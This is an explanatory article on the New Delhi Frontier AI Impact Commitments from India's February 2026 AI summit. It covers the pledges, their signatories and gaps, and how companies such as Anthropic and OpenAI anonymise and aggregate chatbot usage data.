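# The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

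## The AI summits and India's aims as host

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the New Delhi commitments) are two voluntary pledges that leading AI companies and Indian developers made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Companies agree to publish anonymised and aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems (the usage pledge) and to improve the testing of those systems across languages, cultures and local uses (the evaluation pledge). Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced both pledges on 19 February, the fourth day of the summit.

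"Frontier AI" is a relative term. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the first in the series that includes the New Delhi summit, applied it mainly to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, while an older system did one job, such as recognising faces. Each new generation of models is more capable, so a system at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it at the end of 2026.

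No law requires a voluntary commitment, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking one. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describe such measures as optional and flexible, with a "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action". A committee drafted the guidelines for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which Vaishnaw heads. That leaves peer pressure, reputation and political attention to hold companies to their commitments. In the guidelines' examples, firms publish their test results, competitors and civil society groups report breaches, and parliamentary committees question companies about their efforts. All of this depends on outsiders being able to tell whether a company has kept its word, which is much easier when it has promised a report by a set date than when it has promised a general improvement.

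### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits began on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where twenty-eight countries, including India and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration was mainly about severe risk. The governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and models that depart from what people intend. They also wrote about the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity, but the agenda they set covered only a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them. As Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues recount in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, countries and companies at Bletchley also agreed that states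 would test new models before deployment, and several governments later founded AI safety institutes.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, six months later. In their announcement, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, they already promised to widen the agenda from safety to innovation and inclusivity as well. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), whose title gives the three aims equal rank. India was not among them, but it joined 26 other countries and the EU in the following day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Sixteen AI companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, the closest predecessor of the New Delhi commitments.

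France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) moved the emphasis to access, sustainability and the public interest. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign. British officials thought the statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, according to Singh and colleagues. The American vice president wanted more talk of opportunity and complained that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation.

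Britain, which had hosted the first summit, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. In June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The shift away from safety was therefore well under way before India took over as host.

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. The programme had three *sutras*, or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, called *chakras*. Earlier hosts had focused mostly on how to build and govern powerful models safely, while India's organisers asked what existing models could do for farmers, patients, schools and public offices, and why so much of that remained out of reach.

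Singh and colleagues also counted how often the governments' main statements refer to AI safety:

| Summit | Subject in the title | Governments behind the main statement | References to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 6 |
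| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

A word count is a crude measure, since the texts differ in length and "secure" and "trusted" have partly replaced "safe". The New Delhi working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools, but the governments' final text has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead. The content also changed, however. The New Delhi text does not mention catastrophic harm, biotechnology or loss of control, which were all prominent at Bletchley, and critics of the summit have raised this omission.

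Safety may return as a stated theme at the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of the summit's two priorities. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

### What India wanted as host

India was the first host from the Global South, a term the summit used for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) summed up the government's approach as accessibility, affordability and global cooperation. The "AI for All" slogan reflected four fairly concrete interests.

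India's first aim as host was wider access to computing power, data and models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, wrote in his foreword to the MeitY guidelines that a few global players hold most of these resources. The government is addressing this at home through the IndiaAI Mission, the programme under which the ministry also organised the summit. By the end of August 2025, the mission was offering startups and researchers subsidised use of more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Its public library, AIKosh, held 1,500 datasets and 217 models. The mission had also picked four startups to build Indian foundation models, with support for up to a quarter of their computing costs. At the summit, the government set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

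Access also depends on language, because cheap computing is of little use to farmers if the model handles their language badly. The government already runs Bhashini, a multilingual interface for public services, and at the summit a state-backed project launched BharatGen Param2, a model for 22 Indian languages. The drafting committee had asked for local datasets, so that models would reflect Indian culture, and for standard "evaluation datasets", which developers need in order to check whether a system treats Indian users fairly. Companies would do similar work under the evaluation pledge.

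India also wanted investment in data centres. It produces nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has about 3 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. Investment announcements around the summit came to more than $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of that, Reliance Industries with $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises with $100 billion by 2035. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. These are only plans, some of them a decade long, but they help explain the summit's tone. A government seeking data centres from AI companies has an obvious reason to ask for disclosure and better testing instead of requiring them.

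India's fourth interest was a say in the rules for AI. Indian officials presented a "third way" between the approaches of the major AI powers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a broader hope that middle powers could shape AI and keep its benefits from concentrating in a handful of American and Chinese companies. It found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and some who had shared that hope left with mixed feelings. The American delegation had told the summit that it strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally, which limited what India could get.

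India has continued to seek that say in more than one forum. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led its delegation to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). In November, India signed a declaration on AI supply chains with the United States and eight other countries, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed in the context of competition with China. Signing is somewhat inconsistent with a third way, although a country short of advanced chips has practical reasons to do so.

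### Why India prefers voluntary measures

The form of the New Delhi commitments follows closely from India's domestic policy. MeitY set up a committee in July 2025 to draft AI governance guidelines and published them on 5 November, three months before the summit. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said their guiding principle was "Do No Harm" (News On AIR, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). Another of their principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal.

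The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. It argued that existing law already covers many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and the data protection act deals with training on personal data without consent. The committee therefore wanted the regulators of finance, health and other sectors to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For newer risks it preferred voluntary measures, because they can change quickly and spare a young industry the cost of compliance.

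Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that the EU's AI Act imposes strict obligations according to risk class, whereas India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" and gives developers more freedom.

This position is softer than the European one, but the committee still expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. It named loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI. It expected experience with the voluntary measures to supply the evidence for binding rules, and said companies must therefore publish that evidence in a form that regulators and ordinary users can understand. It also proposed rewards for firms that take part, such as public recognition and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out new systems with some legal protection.

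Sinha argued in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* that the guidelines achieve little beyond letting the government show it had a framework before the summit. The timing fits that reading, but the committee's action plan also lists adopting voluntary commitments among its short-term priorities, and the committee told the government to "deliver tangible outcomes" as summit host. Securing two pledges from companies in February was a direct way to do both.

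### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit also produced a document with a similar name, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which was signed by governments and international organisations rather than companies. It came out on the evening of 21 February, two days after the companies' pledges, with 88 endorsements. Vaishnaw said these came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The figure of 91 is still widely used, but the foreign ministry's list now includes Colombia and has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The declaration has the broadest endorsement of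 any in the summit series. Its signatories include China and Russia, as well as Britain and the United States, which had both stayed out in Paris.

The governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) organised their text around seven themes:

- democratising AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and training
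- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which is largely about energy use

Broad agreement meant weaker commitments. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of a few pages, and the governments merely "take note" of most of the summit's other products, a diplomatic formula that commits them to nothing. Under the first theme, for instance, they take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for sharing access to computing power, data and models. Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and organisations that have endorsed the charter itself.

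The Declaration also does not bind the companies or mention the New Delhi commitments by name. Its closest reference comes under the security theme, where the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

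## What was announced and who signed

Vaishnaw announced the pledges at the summit's opening ceremony on the morning of 19 February, right after a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Vaishnaw spoke for less than four minutes, according to the session transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He named four Indian developers among the participants and read out the main points of the text. He then called the companies' leaders onto the stage, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them for a group photograph.

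Vaishnaw probably announced two commitments, although the transcript is confusing on this point. He introduced "two significant commitments" but then listed four. The first was the usage pledge. The other three all began with "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations" and differed only in their endings, which were about languages and countries, real-world use cases, and the Global South. Digital Watch's summary of the session therefore has four areas of commitment, but Vaishnaw was more probably reading one sentence off the screen in pieces. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) has only two commitments, each with its own title, and the second covers languages, cultures and real-world uses together. IANS is more reliable here because its wording closely matches the summary of the ministry's official statement in MLex's *India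 unveils New Delhi Frontier Commitments at AI summit* (2026).

Some early coverage also reported that nations had agreed to the pledges, which are easy to confuse with the governments' Declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* described the pledges separately, as an addition to the declaration.

It is less clear whether anyone signed a document on the day. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported that the companies had signed a pact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the largest American signatories belong, also described the commitments as "signed in February 2026" in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). However, the transcript records only an announcement and an invitation to the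 stage, and Fortune wrote that the companies "endorsed" the pledges. The difference has little practical importance because the pledges are voluntary.

### What companies agree to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's brief links to the official text, a PDF. Most public accounts instead follow the ministry's statement, in varying detail. IANS gives the titles and most of the qualifiers. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) adds the ways companies may share their findings. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, is the source for the deadline and the reporting channel.

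The findings that companies publish under the usage pledge, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", are to be anonymised and aggregated statistics, while the conversations themselves stay with the company. Anonymising data means removing names and other details that could identify a person. Aggregating it means combining individual records into figures for a group, such as the share of conversations that involve writing software.

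Both Kumar and Fortune call the published product "insights", a term broad enough to cover both a one-page list of popular uses and a long study with detailed tables. A labour ministry would find the study far more useful, but the company chooses which findings to release, and none of the accounts mentions a minimum set of figures, such as a breakdown by country or occupation. Outside researchers receive the company's conclusions but gain no right to the data behind them, so they cannot rerun the analysis or investigate questions the company did not consider.

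The usage pledge is meant to help governments make policy. According to IANS, companies will "work to generate evidence" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation. Kumar reports that Vaishnaw also hoped to learn which new skills workers will need. Usage data can provide only part of this information. A company can see that people ask its chatbot to draft contracts, but it cannot see whether a law firm then hired fewer junior lawyers. Governments would have to combine the companies' figures with employment statistics, so it is appropriate that the companies promise only to "work to generate evidence".

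The Asia Group describes a somewhat larger task, in which companies will also develop "richer measures of AI diffusion across the global economy". Diffusion is the spread of a technology among countries, industries and people. A simple count of users measures it poorly, because a person who asks one question a month counts the same as an engineer who works with an AI system all day. A richer measure might include how often people use AI, for which tasks, and how much of each task they hand over. Companies would have to do some research as well as disclose information. The Asia Group does not name any particular measure, so each signatory could develop its own.

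According to Kumar, companies can share their findings directly or through international collaborations. Direct sharing suits a large company with its own research staff. Collaboration would let several companies contribute figures to a common project, which could put the figures on the same scale and make countries easier to compare. It could also hide how much each company contributed. Nothing in the published accounts requires a company to collaborate.

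### What companies agree to test

The evaluation pledge is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A multilingual evaluation repeats the test in several languages. A contextual evaluation is built around the place where people will use the system, including local customs and institutions, and can expose failures even when the system's grammar is perfect.

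According to IANS, companies will work with governments and "local ecosystems" to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. Datasets supply the raw examples, and benchmarks turn them into fixed questions with a scoring rule. Expertise presumably means people who know a language and a subject well enough to write the questions and judge the answers. IANS does not define "local ecosystems", but the phrase probably includes universities, startups and community organisations.

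The main qualifier comes at the end, where companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". Kumar instead described a promise to develop "flexible tools and benchmarks", whereas IANS's version lets companies choose whatever tests they like. There are decent reasons to allow this, since a speech company and a chatbot company need different tests, and a method that works for Hindi may fail for a language with very little written text. But two companies can both report better results in Bengali from different tests, and no outsider could tell which system serves Bengali speakers better.

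Accounts differ on how much testing the pledge requires. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers from civil society groups and universities, describes it as a clear though nonbinding requirement that companies conduct multilingual evaluations of their models. The Asia Group is less definite, writing of "improving how AI systems are assessed". The Frontier Model Forum gives the weakest version, in which the commitments "recognize the need" to develop such evaluations. IANS's wording, the closest to the ministry's, is mostly about creating the materials for tests. Under that wording, a company could help build a Tamil benchmark, never run its own models on it, and still claim to have met the pledge, though this would defeat the pledge's purpose. So Bhatia and colleagues probably describe that purpose correctly but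 slightly overstate what the wording requires.

The accounts also do not say that companies must publish their test results. In this respect the evaluation pledge is weaker than the usage pledge, which centres on publication. A company could strengthen its evaluations by testing its models in many languages and still keep all the scores private.

It is also unclear what the tests should measure. The stated aims are better performance for diverse populations and wider access to good AI, which suggests tests of accuracy and usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum, however, cites the pledge in a brief about checking whether a model will give dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when the user writes in a language other than English. "Evaluation" is broad enough to cover both kinds of test, but safety is not among the stated aims, so Fortune's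 subheading, "A pair of safety commitments", is misleading. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the pledges made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

### A deadline but no targets

According to The Asia Group, the usage pledge calls for companies to publish their findings "by the next AI Summit", which is in Geneva in June 2027, sixteen months after the announcement. If the Swiss government moved the summit, the deadline would move too. The pledge seems to require only one publication, so a company that released a single set of figures in March 2026 could say it had finished, even though policymakers need repeated figures to see a trend.

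The Asia Group gives no deadline for the evaluation pledge, so a company that arrived in Geneva with no progress on languages would not have missed one. Companies may still treat Geneva as the time to show progress on both pledges, and the host government has good reason to ask them to.

The Asia Group writes that companies are expected to report through established channels "such as" the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. This wording allows companies to use other channels instead.

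None of the accounts includes a baseline for either pledge, or any number or target, such as a minimum number of languages, a share of users or countries that the published findings must cover, or a level of accuracy that a system must reach. Without a baseline, such as a model's accuracy on medical questions in Marathi in February 2026, nobody can say in 2027 how much a company has improved.

The companies could easily have set a number of languages. At the summit, Sarvam AI launched models that support 22 Indian languages, and Cohere's research arm released models for more than 70. Leaving out accuracy targets was reasonable in 2026, because many languages still lack good tests, and creating them is part of the pledge. But the lack of tests does not explain why the companies did not at least name the languages they would start with.

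### The signatories

The Asia Group published the fullest list, which has eleven organisations. The table adds what each one makes and the first name in the transcript that probably goes with it.

| Signatory | Country | What it makes | Name called to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Nova models and cloud computing | David |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude models | Dario |
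| Google | United States | Gemini models | Sundar |
| Meta | United States | Meta AI assistant | "Alexander" |
| Microsoft | United States | Copilot assistants and cloud computing | Brad |
| OpenAI | United States | ChatGPT and the GPT models | Sam |
| Cohere | Canada | Models for businesses | "Joel" |
| BharatGen | India | Text and speech models for Indian languages | "Bharat" or Ganesh |
| Gnani.ai | India | Speech recognition and voice assistants | Ganesh |
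| Sarvam AI | India | Language and speech models, and a chatbot | Pratyush |
| Soket AI | India | Language models for Indian languages | Abhishek |

Other sources support most of this list. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from another consultancy, DGA Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Sarvam as signatories. Telecomlive lists nine of the eleven, omitting Amazon and Cohere, so the evidence that those two signed comes mainly from The Asia Group.

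Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are easy to recognise in the transcript. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) also identified Alexandr Wang of Meta in the group photograph, which explains the transcript's "Alexander". The remaining matches are inferences from first names. "Brad" fits Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. "David" fits David Zapolsky, who ran Amazon's legal and global affairs, and "Joel" is a plausible mishearing of Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer. If those last two matches are right, they are independent evidence that Amazon and Cohere signed.

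On the Indian side, Pratyush Kumar co-founded Sarvam and Abhishek Upperwal founded Soket. The transcript mentions only one Ganesh, although Ganesh Gopalan heads Gnani.ai and Ganesh Ramakrishnan leads BharatGen. "Bharat" may be a fragment of "BharatGen".

Only "Andrew", the twelfth name, has no organisation on the list. He may be Andrew Jackson, chief AI officer of G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. The National (2026) reported that G42 signed a separate agreement on responsible AI at the summit the following day, and quoted Jackson on the agreement. G42 was also planning a supercomputer in India and had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. These links make him a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because none of the published lists includes G42.

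The total is uncertain too. The Asia Group introduces its list with "including", so it may not be complete, and the list names Anthropic twice, perhaps in place of another company. A figure of 13 developers has also circulated, probably from the ministry's round-up of the summit, which Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* dates to 2 March. If 13 is right, The Asia Group's list is missing two signatories, and G42 would account for only one of them. Eleven is therefore best read as the number of signatories named in a published list, and the true number may be slightly higher.

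The photograph is weak evidence that Google DeepMind signed separately from Google. Perrigo placed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in the line-up with Modi, but he is not among those called to the stage in the transcript, and Pichai was already there for Google.

Early reports had the most trouble with the Indian names, which were misheard from the minister's speech. Digital Watch's transcript has "Bharat Jain, Jani, and Socket" for BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, and its summary describes Bharat Jain as an individual. A PTI story in ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, had "Bharatjan, Yani and Soket". IANS had all four names right on the same day.

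The ministry that announced the pledges also supports all four Indian organisations known to have made them, so it has a closer relationship with them than with the foreign signatories. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists all four among the developers that the IndiaAI Mission selected to build Indian models. BharatGen is a research consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and the other three are startups. These four may be easier to hold to their word because they have future funding to consider, but their signatures are also weak evidence of what an independent Indian company would accept.

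The pledges require different amounts of work from the two groups. Sarvam sells models for Indian languages, so testing in those languages is part of making its product. A company like Microsoft or Google serves users in most of the world's countries, so its share of the evaluation pledge could be enormous. The usage pledge also involves more work for the large companies, because they hold records of far more conversations. According to the published accounts, however, all signatories have the same duties regardless of size.

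Several of the foreign companies also had business to announce in India that week. Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market, Fortune reported. OpenAI became the first customer of a new data centre business at Tata Consultancy Services. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. The two promises were flexible, so companies with such plans could gain the host country's goodwill without committing to much.

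### Who is missing

The best comparison is with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists their sixteen signatories in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Seven of them are also on The Asia Group's list for New Delhi: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nine Seoul signatories not on that list are G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. None of the four Indian developers on the New Delhi list signed the Seoul commitments.

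The known signatories in New Delhi come from only three countries, fewer than Seoul's, which included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. No developer from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia is on the New Delhi list, even though the pledges are about the Global South.

The most important absentees are xAI, Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, because they all develop large general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had accepted the Seoul commitments, and there is no public explanation for its absence from the New Delhi list. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, the leading French developer, gave a keynote at the summit. He argued that governments, hospitals and other institutions need control over the AI they depend on, including the ability to turn it on and off. Neither pledge deals with who controls the technology,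 but Mensch did not give that as a reason for staying off the list.

There are more obvious possible reasons for the absence of Chinese developers. Perrigo wrote that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and described the country as India's strategic adversary. The Chinese government still endorsed the Declaration a few days later, so China did not boycott everything the summit produced. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had not made the Seoul commitments either. Zhipu is the only Chinese company that made those commitments but is not among the known signatories of the new ones.

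These gaps limit what governments can learn from the usage pledge. Even if every known signatory publishes detailed findings, those findings will not directly cover people who use Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's assistant. The findings will also miss some use of the signatories' own models, because developers receive no records when someone downloads a model and runs it on a private computer.

Developers that did not sign could still adopt the same practices. The ministry appears to count 13 signatories, two more than The Asia Group's eleven. The additional two may have joined after the ceremony, or the first lists may have missed them.

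## Publishing how people use AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all published figures on AI use before they made the usage pledge. No public account of the pledge prescribes a method, so the methods they used are the best guide to what publishing "anonymised and aggregated" findings involves.

### From a conversation to a statistic

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so a company cannot publish the conversations themselves, and there are too many for its staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a system in which language models read the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study of OpenAI's chatbot, also uses automated classification.

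Suppose a pharmacist in Nashik asks a chatbot to help her complain to a supplier about a late insulin delivery. Her message can affect the published figures only if it is in the company's sample. Tamkin and colleagues drew a random sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, leaving out business customers. The ChatGPT study covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI moved to a regular series called Signals, and its first release used 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by the time of the 2025 study, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, a message has roughly a one in 750,000 chance of entering a month's sample.

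OpenAI removes identifying details from the sampled messages before it analyses them. In Clio, a model summarises each conversation and is instructed to omit anything private. Meera's request might become "the user wants help writing a complaint to a supplier", with no name, town or medicine.

A language model then classifies every message using categories that OpenAI chose in advance. It labels whether the message is likely to be part of someone's job, and whether the user is asking for information, wants ChatGPT to do something, or is just expressing a thought. It also assigns one of 24 detailed topics, which OpenAI merges into seven broad ones such as writing and technical help. Meera's message would count as work, as "doing" and as writing. For American users, OpenAI also matches messages to activities in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks.

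Clio finds its categories in the conversations themselves. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set number of centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one and moves each centre to the middle of its group, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description, and Clio sorts the thousands of groups under a few dozen broader headings. Meera's complaint might go in a group called "draft business correspondence". This approach can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about, but the groups may change from one study to the next, which makes trends harder to follow. Anthropic therefore also maps conversations to O*NET tasks for its Economic Index, the series of reports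 that grew out of Clio.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and they warned that the models can misread slang, sarcasm and missing context. Anthropic later found that a badly worded question can also put conversations into misleading categories. Those errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category, as Anthropic wrote in August 2026.

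Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person could hold hundreds of conversations on the same subject. A final model reads the remaining descriptions and deletes any that still contain private information, which for Anthropic includes details that identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the finished groups. OpenAI used a similar size limit in its 2025 study, with a minimum of 100 users. In Signals, it merges rare work activities into an "other" category.

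OpenAI also uses differential privacy, adding random noise to the counts before publishing them. It draws the noise from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how much a single message could change the results. In the first version of Signals, one message could enter at most 21 tables with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so its combined effect was at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. OpenAI set the noise to meet a standard written as ε = 2. Under this standard, including or leaving out any one message can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance for failure. The guarantee covers single messages rather than people, so it is weaker for someone with several messages in the sample. Because the sample is a tiny part of all messages, OpenAI can meet the standard with fairly little noise, which can distort the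 count for a category with five messages but hardly affects one with 30,000.

Clio has no such mathematical guarantee. Its results are written descriptions, and differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that layered protections like Clio's can still leak private details. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and described further safeguards it was exploring. Anonymity also depends on the company's own rules. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and can trace results back to individual accounts, although only a few staff may see those results.

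The public gets the results as charts, data files or both. The first Signals release had 16 data files that anyone could reuse with attribution. But OpenAI published its figures for India only as charts, so an Indian researcher could view them but not download the data.

### How a minimum group size hides a small language

Protecting small groups is often incompatible with learning about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company samples 100,000 conversations and publishes figures only for groups with at least 200 conversations. If speakers of a small language account for 0.15 per cent of the sample, or 150 conversations, the published figures will omit that language.

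Doubling the sample would yield 300 conversations in the language, enough to include it in the tables. But an education ministry would want to know what people use AI for in that language. If the 300 conversations were divided evenly among ten topics, each topic would have 30, too few to be included. The company would need 2,000 conversations in the language to show every topic, and therefore a total sample of about 1.3 million.

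The company has cheaper options. It could pool several months of data, which would hide recent changes, or combine related languages, which would hide the differences between them. It could also sample more conversations in small languages. This is probably the best option for a large company, although it would have to analyse a larger share of those speakers' private messages. Lowering the minimum is riskier, because if only a dozen people in a district write to a chatbot in a certain language, a published line about their health questions could let neighbours identify one family.

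OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) had a similar limit. OpenAI named Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese as the languages with the largest percentage growth in their share of users, but considered only languages with at least a million active users. ChatGPT had more than a billion users by then, so a language with less than about 0.1 per cent of them could not appear, however fast it was growing. The limit may have more to do with statistical reliability than with privacy, but it has the same effect on small languages.

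OpenAI also assigns each person a single language, the one they use in the most messages. Someone who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Santali, a language of eastern India, counts as an English user. This may matter a great deal in India, where many people seem to write to ChatGPT in English. India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, yet the leading languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Usage figures are therefore least informative about the languages for which the companies also promised better tests.

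### Measuring use per person

Large countries tend to have a lot of AI use because they have a lot of people. A per-person usage index corrects for this by dividing a country's share of conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. An index of 1 means the two shares are equal. For example, a country with 6 per cent of conversations and 18 per cent of working-age people has an index of 0.33.

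The index compares a country with a world average that includes the country itself. In the illustration, the rest of the world has 94 per cent of conversations and 82 per cent of working-age people, which gives it an index of 1.15. The average working-age person elsewhere therefore has about 3.4 times as many conversations as one in the country, slightly more than the three times a reader might infer from the country's index of 0.33.

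These numbers are close to India's. When Anthropic introduced the index in September 2025, it put India at 0.27, Nigeria at 0.2 and Indonesia at 0.36, against 2.9 for Canada and 4.6 for Singapore. In its next data, from November 2025, Anthropic ranked India second in the world by total use of Claude, with 5.8 per cent, but 101st of 116 countries per person. The sample had 58,098 Indian conversations out of 975,160, which is nearer to 6.0 per cent, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The ranking leaves out the countries with the least use, those with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample.

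By February 2026 India ranked 98th with an index of 0.28, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026). The change is too small to mean much. India's use could still be growing rapidly, because its index would stay at 0.28 if use doubled everywhere. The index also counts conversations instead of people, so a few thousand programmers who use Claude all day can raise it as much as a far larger number of occasional users.

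### What existed before the pledge

Anthropic had the longest record of the three. Tamkin and colleagues reported in December 2024 that building web and mobile apps made up over 10 per cent of Claude conversations. The first Economic Index followed in February 2025 and used about a million conversations from a single week, filtered to those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In 2024 Anthropic had said that Clio did not analyse conversations by location, and listed this among its protections against misuse. In September 2025 it began to sort conversations by country and American state, which made it possible to publish findings about India.

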